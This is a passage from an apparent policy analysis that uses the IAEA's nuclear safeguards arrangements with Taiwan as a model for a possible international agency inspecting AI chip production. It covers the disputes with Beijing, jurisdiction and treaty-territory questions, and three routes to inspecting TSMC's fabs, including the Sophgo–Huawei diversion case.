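The agreement allows inspectors to check what is on Taiwan's inventory, which lists equipment, facilities and material from the United States and any plutonium that Taiwan produces with them. The inventory also covers nuclear material from other countries once someone uses it in a listed item. Fuel from a third country therefore becomes subject to safeguards when it enters an American-supplied reactor, even if the paperwork arrives later. Any other building is on the inventory while it holds listed equipment or material.

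The two governments jointly report each shipment to the IAEA, normally within two weeks of its arrival, giving the quantity, composition, sender and recipient. The IAEA then has thirty days to list the items in Taiwan's inventory or explain that it cannot safeguard them. Taiwan may not move listed material into a new facility until the agency has accepted that facility. The United States also has an inventory, which covers nuclear material that Taiwan sends there, so the obligations are formally mutual.

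Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, where nobody can weigh it directly. Section 12 therefore requires each government to report how much plutonium it has produced and lets the IAEA check the calculation. If a government and the IAEA disagree, the IAEA's figure applies until they settle the matter.

Under section 6, the United States agreed to suspend its inspection rights over each item while the item is on Taiwan's inventory. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency can no longer ensure that an item is free of military use, section 7 automatically removes the item from the inventory. The American rights then apply again, and the IAEA may share its information about the item with the United States to help it exercise those rights.

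This fallback limited what Beijing could gain by ending the inspections. If the IAEA had withdrawn in the 1970s, American inspectors could have returned to the American-supplied sites. Beijing may have preferred the agency's staff, although no document from the period shows that it reasoned this way. The Canadian reactor had no such fallback. Canada had also recognised Beijing in 1970 and broken off relations with Taipei, which made it harder for Canada to carry out its own inspections.

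Under Section 23, the Board responds to a violation by first calling on the government concerned to correct it. If that government does not do so within a reasonable time, the Board can release the IAEA from its duty to inspect, which restores the American rights. The Board can also use the measures in the agency's statute, such as cutting off assistance, demanding the return of equipment and reporting the matter to the UN Security Council. The statute's drafters wrote these measures mainly for members, and Taiwan is no longer one.

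Inspectors need legal protection to do their work, so Section 25 obliges Taipei to apply the IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities to them and to the agency's property. The general rules on inspectors also let a government object to a particular inspector the agency proposes. Taipei can therefore keep out an individual it distrusts, but it cannot refuse inspection altogether.

Any party can take a dispute to binding arbitration. If two parties are involved, each appoints an arbitrator and those two choose a chair. If all three are involved, each appoints one and the three choose two more. If a party refuses to appoint an arbitrator, another party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Taiwan could not bring a case before that court, but it has equal standing in the tribunal. The Board's decisions can take effect while the tribunal deliberates,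 so a government cannot delay inspection by starting a case.

INFCIRC/158 lasts as long as the American cooperation agreement or any successor to it. The provision for a successor helped after Washington moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979. The unofficial offices that replaced the American and Taiwanese embassies later negotiated a new cooperation agreement, which took effect in 2014. A party can withdraw from INFCIRC/158 on six months' notice, but the agreement continues to cover plutonium that Taiwan has produced until the IAEA ends safeguards on it. Taipei therefore could not build up a stock of plutonium under inspection and then remove it from safeguards by withdrawing.

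### The dispute of 1971 and 1972

On 9 December 1971, three days after the signing of INFCIRC/158, the IAEA's Board resolved that only the government in Beijing had the right to represent China in the agency. Taipei lost its membership, but Beijing did not take up a seat. The IAEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, now had two inspection agreements with a government that the Board had excluded.

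Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from secret telegrams that Romania's embassy in Vienna sent home in 1972, which the Wilson Center has published in translation. Romania was friendly to Beijing, had proposed the Board's resolution, and considered inspections in Taiwan a violation of it. Its diplomats relied on conversations with IAEA officials and with Canadian and Chinese diplomats, so their account of other people's motives is second-hand. They are more credible on the main events, because they had no reason to invent an inspection they opposed.

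In March the embassy reported that the IAEA's legal department considered agreements from before the December resolution valid unless the Board decided otherwise (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*, 1972). The department would treat silence from the Board as a lack of objection. The Secretariat could therefore continue the inspections unless Beijing's supporters obtained a Board decision to stop them.

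The embassy also alleged that the Secretariat had published INFCIRC/158 under American pressure and delayed it until after a Board meeting that opened on 29 February so that the governors would not discuss inspections. The circular is dated 8 March, which fits the alleged timing but does not prove the motive.

*Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (Aninoiu, 1972) reports that by April the IAEA was planning an inspection for May or June. The United States, Canada, the agency's American deputy director general and its Japanese legal director insisted on it. The legal director said his government thought abandoning inspections would endanger Japan. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, wanted to visit Beijing to discuss the inspection and Chinese participation in the agency. Aninoiu also described a compromise under which the IAEA would inspect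 quietly and keep Beijing informed of every detail.

Nothing in the telegrams suggests that Beijing agreed to this. In September, Popescu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*, reported Eklund's position, as described by an IAEA official. Eklund would feel obliged to inspect the Canadian reactor unless the Board or the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, cancelled the agreements that autumn. Neither body did.

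A few days before the inspection, Aninoiu (1972) reported in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* that the Secretariat had set it for 23 to 25 October. Canada had requested it as the reactor's supplier. A Canadian diplomat told the Romanians that his government was partly responsible for the peaceful use of what it had supplied, and that inspection protected the whole region, including China. The inspector, an American on the IAEA's staff, would also check equipment the United States had delivered earlier.

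In a telegram to Ecobescu on 29 November 1972, Aninoiu reported that an IAEA official had said "nothing worrying" came up during the inspection. The Canadian reactor was still under construction, so inspectors had mainly looked at its progress and met its managers. Aninoiu called this the IAEA's first inspection in Taiwan, but it was probably only the first visit to the reactor, because the agency had held inspection rights on the island since 1964.

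Beijing rejected the Canadian argument. A counsellor at China's embassy in Vienna told the Romanians that Canada had sought tacit approval for further inspections, and that Beijing had refused to accept any future contact between the IAEA and Taiwan (Aninoiu's telegram of 30 November 1972 to Ecobescu). The counsellor's account is secondhand, but it matches Beijing's public position at the time.

Romania could have raised the matter at the Board's December meeting. Aninoiu advised against it because Beijing had not asked for help and seemed willing to stay out of the IAEA for some time. He and the Secretariat believed that stopping the inspections would not bring Beijing in. If they were right, the inspections were not the reason China stayed out in 1972, although Beijing objected to them. China remained outside the agency for another eleven years.

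### China's request in 1983

The IAEA's General Conference admitted China by acclamation on 11 October 1983. According to *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (IAEA, 1984), China's delegate, Wang Shu, then said that Taipei had joined the agency and signed the NPT by "usurping China's name" and that its acts were void. Wang recalled the Board's 1971 resolution and expected the IAEA to make its safeguards relationship with Taiwan "non-governmental".

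Wang did not ask the IAEA to stop inspecting, a large change from 1972, when Beijing rejected any contact. Formally, he was making a request rather than setting a condition, because the conference had already approved China's membership. The parties may have settled the matter privately beforehand, but the public record does not show it.

No other delegate responded to the remarks about Taiwan. The American delegate, Richard Kennedy, had just welcomed China's entry by saying that, for the first time, all countries with significant nuclear programmes would be members. Taiwan had four operating power reactors by then and was not a member. Kennedy's remark was accurate only if Taiwan did not count as a country, or counted as part of China.

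According to the IAEA, China's membership took effect on 1 January 1984 and its safeguards agreement followed in September 1989. For more than five years after China joined, the agency had a safeguards agreement for Taiwan but none for the mainland.

Beijing called Taipei's treaty acts void, yet IAEA inspectors entered Taiwan under agreements that Taipei had signed. Beijing has never had to resolve this contradiction. It could have insisted on cancelling the agreements and signing new ones in its own name, but instead it accepted a new description of the IAEA's relationship with Taiwan and left the agreements in place as the legal basis for inspections.

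### What "non-governmental" means in practice

*Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (IAEA, 2024) states that the IAEA's relations with "the authorities in Taiwan, China" are non-governmental under a Board decision, which it does not date. The agency still needs a counterpart in Taiwan that can open facilities to inspectors and compel operators to keep accounts of nuclear material. This is the Nuclear Safety Commission, the government body that regulates Taiwan's reactors. "Non-governmental" is therefore a rule about how the IAEA describes its dealings with Taipei, and does not limit the agency to dealing with private companies.

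Since 1995 the Nuclear Safety Commission has kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's representative office in Austria to liaise with the IAEA. It says the activities it coordinates with the agency include routine inspections, unannounced inspections and other visits. A chip inspectorate would need the same kind of everyday contact, because someone would have to arrange entry to the fabs and answer questions about the records.

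The clearest test came in 1998, when the IAEA gained wider access in Taiwan. The previous year it had adopted a Model Additional Protocol, a standard supplement to safeguards agreements. The IAEA wanted it because Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons partly at places inspectors did not normally visit. Under the protocol, a government reports more of its nuclear activities, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

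States normally accept these measures by signing an Additional Protocol as a party, but Taiwan accepted them through an exchange of letters between its nuclear regulator and the IAEA. Taiwan did so early. By the end of 1998, only five states on the IAEA's list had brought an Additional Protocol into force. China's took effect in 2002 and the United States' in 2009.

This episode matters more for an AI agency than the survival of the older agreements, which predated China's membership in the IAEA. By 1998 China had been a member for fourteen years, and it remained one after the IAEA took on new rights in Taiwan by dealing directly with a Taiwanese regulator. But the letters extended an existing inspection system, and the measures came from a standard text for every country. Beijing might react differently to a new system designed around Taiwan's factories.

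The IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan, but official lists keep Taiwan separate from states. The 2024 list has a table of states with Additional Protocols, and Taiwan appears only in a note. In August 2025, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and added "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. Another footnote carries the usual disclaimer about legal status.

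Because of the label, Taiwan has no vote on the IAEA's budget or safeguards rules, although it has to follow those rules. When Director General Rafael Grossi visited Beijing in 2023, he told the foreign minister that the agency took China's concerns about Taiwan seriously, according to Global Times' *IAEA will not endorse any country's discharge of nuclear-contaminated wastewater* (2023). The state newspaper did not report what the concerns were. The remark suggests that Beijing still watches how the IAEA treats Taiwan, four decades after accepting the inspections.

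Nuclear inspectors in Taiwan could soon have more work. The two reactors at Maanshan, Taiwan's last operating nuclear power plant, shut down in July 2024 and May 2025, and the plant's owner has since applied to restart them (World Nuclear News' *Taipower applies to restart Maanshan plant*). Focus Taiwan reported that the regulator had finished its technical review by September 2026, but final approval was still pending. Safeguards continue whether or not the reactors restart, because spent fuel contains plutonium long after a reactor closes.

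### Taiwan's nuclear weapons research

Inspection did not prevent Taiwan from working on nuclear weapons. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, prompted a programme that lasted until 1988 and brought Taiwan within one or two years of having a weapon, according to *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Defense One, 2020), an opinion article by the non-proliferation researcher Andrea Stricker. At least one of the two current safeguards agreements was in force for most of the programme.

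The Canadian reactor was the main worry because it ran on natural uranium and heavy water, a combination that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. India used plutonium from a similar Canadian-supplied reactor for its first nuclear test in 1974. In the telegram of 29 November 1972, Aninoiu passed on a warning from within the IAEA that Taiwan would be able to produce 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year.

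A rough calculation supports the lower end of that range. The reactor could produce 40 megawatts of heat, so running at full power for 300 days a year would generate 12,000 megawatt-days. A reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, or roughly 10.8 kilograms a year at that output. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough that someone might be able to make one bomb.

Taiwan would also have needed to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing, and Washington concentrated on preventing this. In 1976 Taipei promised the United States that it would not reprocess fuel. The following year, American officials pressed it to dismantle facilities related to reprocessing and temporarily shut down the Canadian reactor. The research still continued in some form. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute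 and a CIA informant, left for the United States. Washington then made Taipei close the reactor permanently.

IAEA inspectors made it harder to remove fuel from the reactor undetected. But the safeguards agreements applied to listed items, so inspectors had little access to weapons research that used no listed material, such as work on explosives or bomb design. An informant gave Washington evidence that inspectors could not get. Washington could act on that evidence because Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel.

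Taiwan's later record is much better. Defense One reports that the IAEA has concluded every year since 2006 that all nuclear material in Taiwan is in peaceful use, a finding the agency calls a "broader conclusion". The IAEA needs the wider access of the Additional Protocol to reach that finding, so the letters of 1998 had practical effects.

American pressure might not work the same way for chips. Washington did not want Taiwan to have nuclear weapons, so it used its influence to support the inspectors' goal. If a fab in Taiwan were hiding accelerators for an American company or the US government, Washington would have less reason to force their disclosure. China would rely on the agency to detect that kind of cheating, and could not expect the United States to enforce the rules as it did in 1988.

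### What carries over to chip fabs

INFCIRC/133 and INFCIRC/158 were already in force when the IAEA Board excluded Taipei, so continuing these safeguards agreements required no new vote. An AI agency would have no such agreement to continue, because none exists for chips. If the United States and China founded the agency together, as Scher and colleagues propose, Beijing could reject its arrangement for Taiwan before the first inspection.

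The founders could try to repeat the nuclear sequence, with Washington, Taipei and a small inspectorate starting to count chips before China joined, then renaming the relationship when it did. But Beijing would recognise the plan and might see it as an attempt to present it with a fait accompli. Twelve years also passed between the signing of INFCIRC/158 and China's request to rename the relationship, which is far too long for an agency meant to include both leading AI powers and keep track of a fast-moving technology.

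Beijing benefited from nuclear inspections because they made it harder for Taiwan, a rival government nearby, to build a bomb. Chip inspections would give Beijing information about American companies' purchases, but would not deprive Taipei of any capability. TSMC would keep making chips for those companies, and international inspectors would confirm that the production followed the rules.

The supplier's role is the part of Taiwan's nuclear safeguards that would apply best to AI. TSMC's fabs depend on foreign machines, including Dutch lithography equipment. An AI agency could inventory those machines and adopt the nuclear safeguards rule that covers anything processed in a listed item. Every wafer processed in a listed machine would then be subject to inspection, regardless of who designed its chips. The supplier governments could join the treaty without dispute.

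But the United States had secured a right to inspect under the 1955 agreement, so the IAEA took over an existing right. Suppliers sold the machines now in Taiwan's fabs without requiring that an international agency be allowed to count the wafers. Supplier governments could attach that condition to new machines, and perhaps to spare parts and maintenance, much as American export rules already restrict some chips that foreign fabs make with American technology. TSMC would have strong reasons to agree, since its machines need regular servicing. Its consent and Taipei's would still matter for the machines already in use.

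A fallback like section 7 would need a supplier other than the United States. If the AI agency had to leave, a direct copy of the nuclear clause would let American inspectors return, and China would then depend on the United States to report how many chips American companies had bought. Beijing might more readily accept the Netherlands, which supplies the lithography machines, as the fallback inspector. This would only reduce the problem, because the Dutch government also has a stake in the semiconductor industry and cooperates with Washington on export controls.

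Section 12 offers a useful way to handle uncertain counts. Inspectors first have to estimate both the plutonium inside fuel and the number of working dies on an unfinished wafer. If a foundry and an AI agency disagreed about the yield, the agency's estimate could stand until they had counted and tested the rejects. This would remove the incentive to prolong an argument, but an error by the agency would be expensive for the foundry.

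INFCIRC/133 suggests that a supplier government need not sign, because the IAEA and Taipei agreed on those inspections by themselves. The 1998 letters are a more recent model for such an agreement, with a technical regulator as the agency's counterpart. Taiwan has no chip regulator equivalent to its Nuclear Safety Commission. The economics ministry handles export controls, and Beijing kept its minister out of the APEC meeting in Guangzhou. Taipei could set up a separate technical office with the power to enter fabs and demand their records, and have that office exchange letters with an AI agency.

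## Jurisdiction: who can admit inspectors and who answers for a violation

An exchange of letters with a technical office in Taipei would help only if Taipei is the right authority to ask. The argument's second premise is that an agency needs a legal relation with whoever controls access to the fabs. Beijing could say that it is the responsible government, Washington could say that American rules already govern what TSMC may ship, and TSMC could say that it owns the buildings. Each would have a point, because "jurisdiction" covers several kinds of authority. One government usually holds all of them, but in Hsinchu they are divided.

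### Four kinds of authority over one fab

| Kind of authority | Who has it over a fab in Hsinchu | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sovereignty | Beijing claims it and Taipei rejects the claim | Object to what others sign |
| Effective control | Taipei | Issue visas, search buildings, prosecute |
| Authority over the company | Taipei as TSMC's home regulator; Washington through American technology | Demand records, stop shipments, impose penalties |
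| Responsibility under a treaty | Whoever agrees to be bound | Answer to the agency for a breach |

Taiwan's nuclear agreement with the IAEA and the United States covers items "within the jurisdiction" of Taipei's government. In 1971 Washington still recognised that government as the government of China, so the parties did not need to say whether "jurisdiction" meant sovereignty or control. In an AI treaty, Beijing would take the same phrase to mean sovereignty, while Taipei would take it to mean control. The agency's founders could avoid this ambiguity by identifying authorities by their function, as in "the authorities that license the factory".

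A government can also be responsible for territory it does not control. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Moldova still had to use whatever diplomatic, economic and legal means it had to protect the rights of people in the breakaway region of Transnistria. A similar duty for Beijing in Taiwan would be dangerous, because Beijing's means include trade sanctions and a large coastguard. Taipei and Washington would probably reject any text that Beijing could cite as a reason to stop chip shipments at sea.

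### What China's signature would cover

A treaty's territorial application is the territory for which it binds a party. Under the default rule in Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless the treaty or other evidence shows a different intention, as Cambridge International Law Journal's *Symposium on the VCLT, ILC and Investor-State Disputes* explains.

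If Beijing joined an AI treaty for "China" and the text did not mention Taiwan, Beijing would say the treaty covered the island. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty by default binds a party in respect of its entire territory, which Beijing says includes Taiwan. A government that acknowledges Beijing's claim without endorsing it could answer that Article 29 does not determine what a state's territory is.

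After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukrainian investors sued Russia under a treaty that protects investments on its territory, and at least five tribunals accepted their cases. The tribunals relied on Russia's actual control of Crimea and did not require that control to be lawful. By that test, Taiwan would fall outside the territory for which Beijing signs. But the cases differ because Russia controlled Crimea, which most governments say it does not own, while Beijing claims Taiwan without controlling it. According to the journal, it is also doubtful that the drafters of Article 29 meant it to cover unlawfully held territory.

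If Beijing's signature covered Taiwan, Beijing would owe the AI agency inspections it could not deliver, and every fab in Hsinchu closed to inspectors would put China in breach. If the signature did not cover Taiwan, nobody would have any obligation to the agency there until Taipei made its own commitment.

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a yearly cap on AI chip production. If negotiators divided that cap into national quotas and counted Taiwan as part of China, chips that TSMC made for Nvidia would use up China's quota. Beijing would then have a practical reason to want Taiwan counted separately.

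### Beijing's declarations of 1972 and 1992

In September 1972, Beijing's foreign minister formally told the UN Secretary-General that any multilateral treaty Chiang Kai-shek's government had signed by "usurping the name" of China since the People's Republic was founded on 1 October 1949 was void. Beijing would examine China's earlier multilateral treaties and decide which to recognise. *Romania CCPR Reservations and Declarations*, a compilation on the UN covenant on civil and political rights, reproduces the message.

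Five years later, the Secretary-General circulated a note with the text of Resolution 2758 and Beijing's message because the IAEA's annual report had referred to "China, Republic of", according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977). An AI agency could expect similar corrections if its staff used the wrong name in a table.

Beijing repeated its position when it joined the NPT in March 1992. The American list of parties to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* records that Taipei signed in 1968 and ratified in January 1970. In its accession document, China called both acts, done "in the name of China", illegal and void. The American list also notes that Taiwan's authorities promise to keep abiding by the treaty and that Washington regards them as bound by it. Beijing joined even though the United States is one of the three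 governments that keep the treaty's documents.

In both declarations, Beijing objects to Taipei acting in China's name. Taiwan did not do this when it joined the WTO and the Pacific fisheries commission, and it would not be doing so if it joined an AI agreement as a "chip-producing entity". Negotiators could therefore argue that the declarations do not apply to such an agreement. Beijing could still reject it, because its wider doctrine is that Taiwan has no separate capacity to make treaties.

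The NPT also shows how treating Taiwan as part of China could weaken inspection. The treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), and China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state. If Taiwan were Chinese territory under the NPT, inspections there would not be required. The IAEA avoids this problem by relying on agreements that Taipei signed itself.

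Beijing has been flexible about who carries out a treaty in Taiwan. It declared that the International Health Regulations apply to all its territory, including Taiwan, but a report by Taiwan's government says the island's disease control centre sends urgent notifications directly to WHO and answers WHO's requests for verification. An AI agency could similarly let Taipei report on chip production without Beijing giving up its claim to Taiwan, but the WHO arrangement does not require Taiwan to admit inspectors.

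### Hong Kong, Macao and other contested territories

Beijing routinely decides treaty by treaty whether its commitments extend to Hong Kong and Macao, the former British and Portuguese territories it governs. The UN covenant on civil and political rights, for example, applies in Hong Kong although China has never ratified it. Other governments make similar choices, as New Zealand did when it excluded the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau from a convention on investment disputes.

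Beijing could exclude Taiwan from its signature in the same way, which would leave room for Taipei to make a separate commitment. But Taipei would probably object to any declaration that listed Taiwan beside Hong Kong and Macao, since the listing would imply that Beijing could have included the island. Beijing might dislike the exclusion too, because excluding Taiwan would look like admitting that it does not govern the island.

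It would be risky for the AI treaty not to say whether it applies to Taiwan. China and Laos signed an investment treaty in 1993, six years before China regained Macao, that did not say whether it would apply there. When a Macao company sued Laos, both governments said the treaty did not cover Macao. The Singapore Court of Appeal nonetheless ruled in September 2016 that the treaty had extended to Macao automatically, according to the American Society of International Law. If the AI treaty gave a court a role, that court could decide the question of Taiwan just as unexpectedly.

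Some treaties have handled divided authority with an explicit clause. When West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975, the United States, Britain and France still held ultimate authority in West Berlin. West Germany declared that the treaty would also apply there "without affecting Allied rights and responsibilities". The clause worked because West Germany and those three governments agreed on it. Beijing and Taipei would find it much harder to agree.

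Cyprus is a closer model. The whole island joined the European Union in 2004, but a protocol suspends EU law wherever the Cypriot government lacks effective control, in practice the Turkish-controlled north. A similar clause would let Beijing keep its claim to Taiwan without answering for the fabs. Taipei would object if the text called Taiwan an uncontrolled part of the People's Republic. The founders could instead suspend the treaty for any factory that a party "does not license or inspect", without saying whose territory it stands on.

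The IAEA has dealt with nuclear sites in Ukraine that one state claims and another controls. These cases differ from Taiwan's in law and history, because Russia seized the sites by force from a state that had governed them. They are useful mainly for seeing what happens to inspectors at disputed sites.

Inspections lapsed at a research reactor in Sevastopol, Crimea. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Tough Nuclear Choice* explains that Ukraine's safeguards agreement covered the reactor, but Ukraine could no longer provide access to it. Russia offered a full inspection, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tests UN Stance on Crimea With Nuclear Reactors Inspection*, while Ukraine urged the IAEA to do nothing that might imply recognition. Arms Control Wonk's *ZNPP* reports that the IAEA ended up relying partly on information it obtained discreetly from Russian sources.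 In 2015, Russia refused to approve the IAEA's annual report because it listed the reactor as being in Ukraine, RFE/RL reports.

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in 2022, and the IAEA has kept experts there since September of that year. The agency still regards the plant as Ukrainian, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. The experts used to travel through Ukraine and across the front line. In early 2025 an outgoing team had to stay weeks longer than planned, and the agency then used a route through Russian-controlled territory. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2025) objected that no rotation could take place without its approval. Director General Rafael Grossi said the agency had changed the route only to protect its staff, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi*.

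An agency can depend on one government for entry while its documents support another government's claim. This arrangement is fragile because either government can treat a travel route or a line in a report as a concession.

### Consent by Taipei

Only Taipei could give inspectors everything they need, from visas and immunity to a police search for missing chips. It could commit itself by delivering a written instrument, as in the fisheries commission, or by exchanging letters, as its nuclear regulator did in 1998.

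President Lai's government could not easily make these commitments alone. A 2015 law requires Taiwan's legislature to approve treaties and agreements that affect people's rights and duties, and opposition parties have held the majority there since 2024. A party friendlier to Beijing might welcome an arrangement that Beijing had accepted, but it might also oppose giving foreign inspectors access to TSMC, the island's most valuable company.

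Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan's economics ministry plans to align its export controls with American ones under a trade agreement with Washington. The aim is to stop restricted buyers from obtaining advanced chips and AI servers through Taiwan. Exporters would probably have to document the final buyer more carefully, and an AI agency could ask Taipei for those records.

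Taipei would want conditions in return. It has not published terms for AI inspections, so those in the right-hand column of the table are inferred from its laws and past conduct.

| Likely condition | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of trade secrets | Taiwan lists chip processes of 14 nanometres and below as core technology, and stealing such secrets for a foreign power can bring up to twelve years in prison | Inspectors would see detailed records only on site, and member governments would receive only totals |
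| A right to refuse inspectors of a given nationality | Citizens of the People's Republic need special permission to enter Taiwan, and IAEA rules already let Taipei object to an individual inspector | Taipei would refuse all inspectors from mainland China, not just particular people |
| No wording that places its fabs under Beijing | Taipei says that neither side is subordinate to the other and that only Taiwan's elected government can represent its people | Taipei would reject a treaty that made its consent depend on Beijing's |

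The nationality condition would be the hardest to reconcile with Chinese membership. Beijing would have little confidence in a team of Americans and Japanese. A broad right of refusal can also damage an inspectorate. In September 2023 Iran barred several IAEA inspectors, and Grossi said they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The founders could let Taipei exclude mainland Chinese inspectors but require it to accept enough others from countries with neither a large chip industry nor a close alliance with Washington.

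Taipei has some flexibility on wording, since it tolerates the IAEA's label "Taiwan, China". It would probably object most firmly to a text it had to sign or an order it had to carry out on Beijing's behalf.

Beijing would object to this route mainly because it involves official contact with Taipei. Taipei also has reason to object, because it would owe duties to a body in which Beijing has a vote and Taipei might not.

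### An arrangement backed by the United States

Washington has authority over TSMC even though the company's main fabs are in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and TSMC's advanced fabs all use American machines. If a chip meets the rule's tests and is going to a restricted buyer or destination, TSMC needs an American licence to ship it, even if the chip never enters the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how Washington applied such a rule to foundries serving two Chinese chip developers in 2023.

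The rules failed in a case that closely resembles the diversion an AI agency would look for. The chair of the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes it in a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products. In 2023 and 2024, millions of dies from those wafers went to Huawei, a Chinese company barred from buying them. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, exposed the scheme when it took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC die inside.

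The US government could act quickly once it knew. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of seven nanometres or below that could run AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025 BIS adopted the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which presumes that chips made on 16-nanometre or finer processes are restricted AI chips unless a foundry shows otherwise in one of several approved ways.

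A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption when their customer is not an approved designer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC responded by preparing to halt some Chinese orders unless the customers obtain American licences. Most Chinese designers would be left with much older processes of 28 or 40 nanometres.

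An AI agency could build on this authority if Washington made inspection a condition of TSMC's export licences and of its access to machines and servicing. The agency would then have an agreement with the United States but not with Taipei.

The existing rules are poorly suited to that purpose. They control where chips go, and a shipment to an American data centre needs no American export licence. China would most want to count those chips. Washington would have to write a new condition covering TSMC's whole output, including chips for the US government, and then enforce it against American companies' wishes.

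Washington can also change the rules whenever it decides to. In January 2026 BIS moved some AI chip exports to China to case-by-case review (BIS 2026), and in November it tightened other controls. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop an earlier worldwide rule on AI chips, but formalised this only in the November 2026 rule, according to its page on measures against remote access. Between the announcement and the formal change, the committee's chair warned that foundries might think the due diligence rule had lapsed too. Inspectors could lose their access just as easily unless the treaty prevented Washington from withdrawing it.

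Beijing also condemns these rules as illegitimate "long-arm" jurisdiction, and an agency that relied on them would be asking China to endorse the measures that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. This route would still involve Taipei, because inspectors would need Taiwanese visas. Taiwan also plans to align with the American rules, which would give its officials a larger part in enforcing them.

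### A contract with TSMC

The agency could also sign a contract with TSMC. The company would let inspectors count wafers and dies. It would also keep records for a set period, pay compensation for breaches and take disputes to private arbitration. Large customers already audit their suppliers in this way. TSMC might agree if buyers such as Nvidia wanted an agency certificate for their chips.

A contract with TSMC would be the easiest form of access for Beijing to accept, because Taiwan's government would not be a party to it. Beijing already deals with the company, which runs a fab in Nanjing. But Taiwan's government owns about 6 per cent of TSMC through a development fund and has a representative on its board, so Beijing could suspect that Taipei was behind the contract. Taipei, in turn, could worry that Beijing might use the Nanjing fab to put pressure on TSMC.

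A contract with TSMC leaves large gaps. TSMC cannot give inspectors immunity, make false declarations a crime or order a packaging company it does not own to open its books. It can also end the contract and pay damages. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, but an engineer who reported cheating by giving production data to foreign inspectors might risk prosecution under Taiwan's secrecy laws, which TSMC could not waive.

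Taipei could fill some of these gaps by passing its own law, without an agreement with the agency. It has done something similar for human rights. Taipei signed the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1967, but eight governments, including the Soviet Union's, rejected the signature because they recognised only Beijing. In 2009 Taiwan's legislature approved the covenant and made it part of domestic law, although the UN would not accept the ratification. Since 2013 Taipei has invited foreign experts to review its compliance, outside the UN procedure.

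A chip law could similarly protect inspectors and whistleblowers and punish false records. Beijing would have no agreement to object to, although it could still criticise the law. But Taipei would have no obligation to the agency, so a later government could repeal the law and the agency could only ask it to reconsider.

### Four thousand missing dies

Suppose inspectors audit a fab in Hsinchu. TSMC's test records show 441,000 working dies for the month, but the packaging plant received only 437,000. A recount confirms that 4,000 are missing. As finished accelerators, they would be worth about $125 million at 2025 H100 prices. This kind of audit would not have found Sophgo's dies, which left TSMC with their paperwork in order.

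No existing treaty covers such a case. The answers in the table follow from how each route would work.

| Question | Consent by Taipei | Arrangement backed by Washington | Contract with TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the notice? | Taipei's technical office, with a copy to TSMC | Washington, which takes it up with TSMC | TSMC |
| Who must remedy the loss? | Taipei | TSMC, under American orders | TSMC, within its legal powers |
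| Who is reported to the agency's board? | Taiwan, under the agreed name | The United States, as the government that guaranteed access | TSMC, with no government named |
| Can Beijing vote on the finding? | Yes, as a member of the board | Yes, as a member of the board | Only on the agency's response, if arbitrators decide whether TSMC broke the contract |

If Taipei consented, the agency could send the notice to Taipei, as under the nuclear agreement, which also requires the IAEA to inform Washington of any finding. An employee's theft of dies would not in itself put Taipei in breach, but failing to search for them, withholding the results from inspectors or leaving a false declaration unpunished would. Beijing would want to hear of any finding at once and might insist that the notice pass through it. The agency could send every board member the same report on the same day, so that Beijing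 received it as a member and not as Taiwan's sovereign.

If the agency relied on Washington to enforce its rules, the company would answer for a violation under ordinary American procedure. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the Commerce Department usually sends the company a letter proposing charges and gives it 30 days to respond. Penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million on the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary for illegal exports to China. The penalty was about twice the value of the shipments, and the settlement also required two internal audits, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

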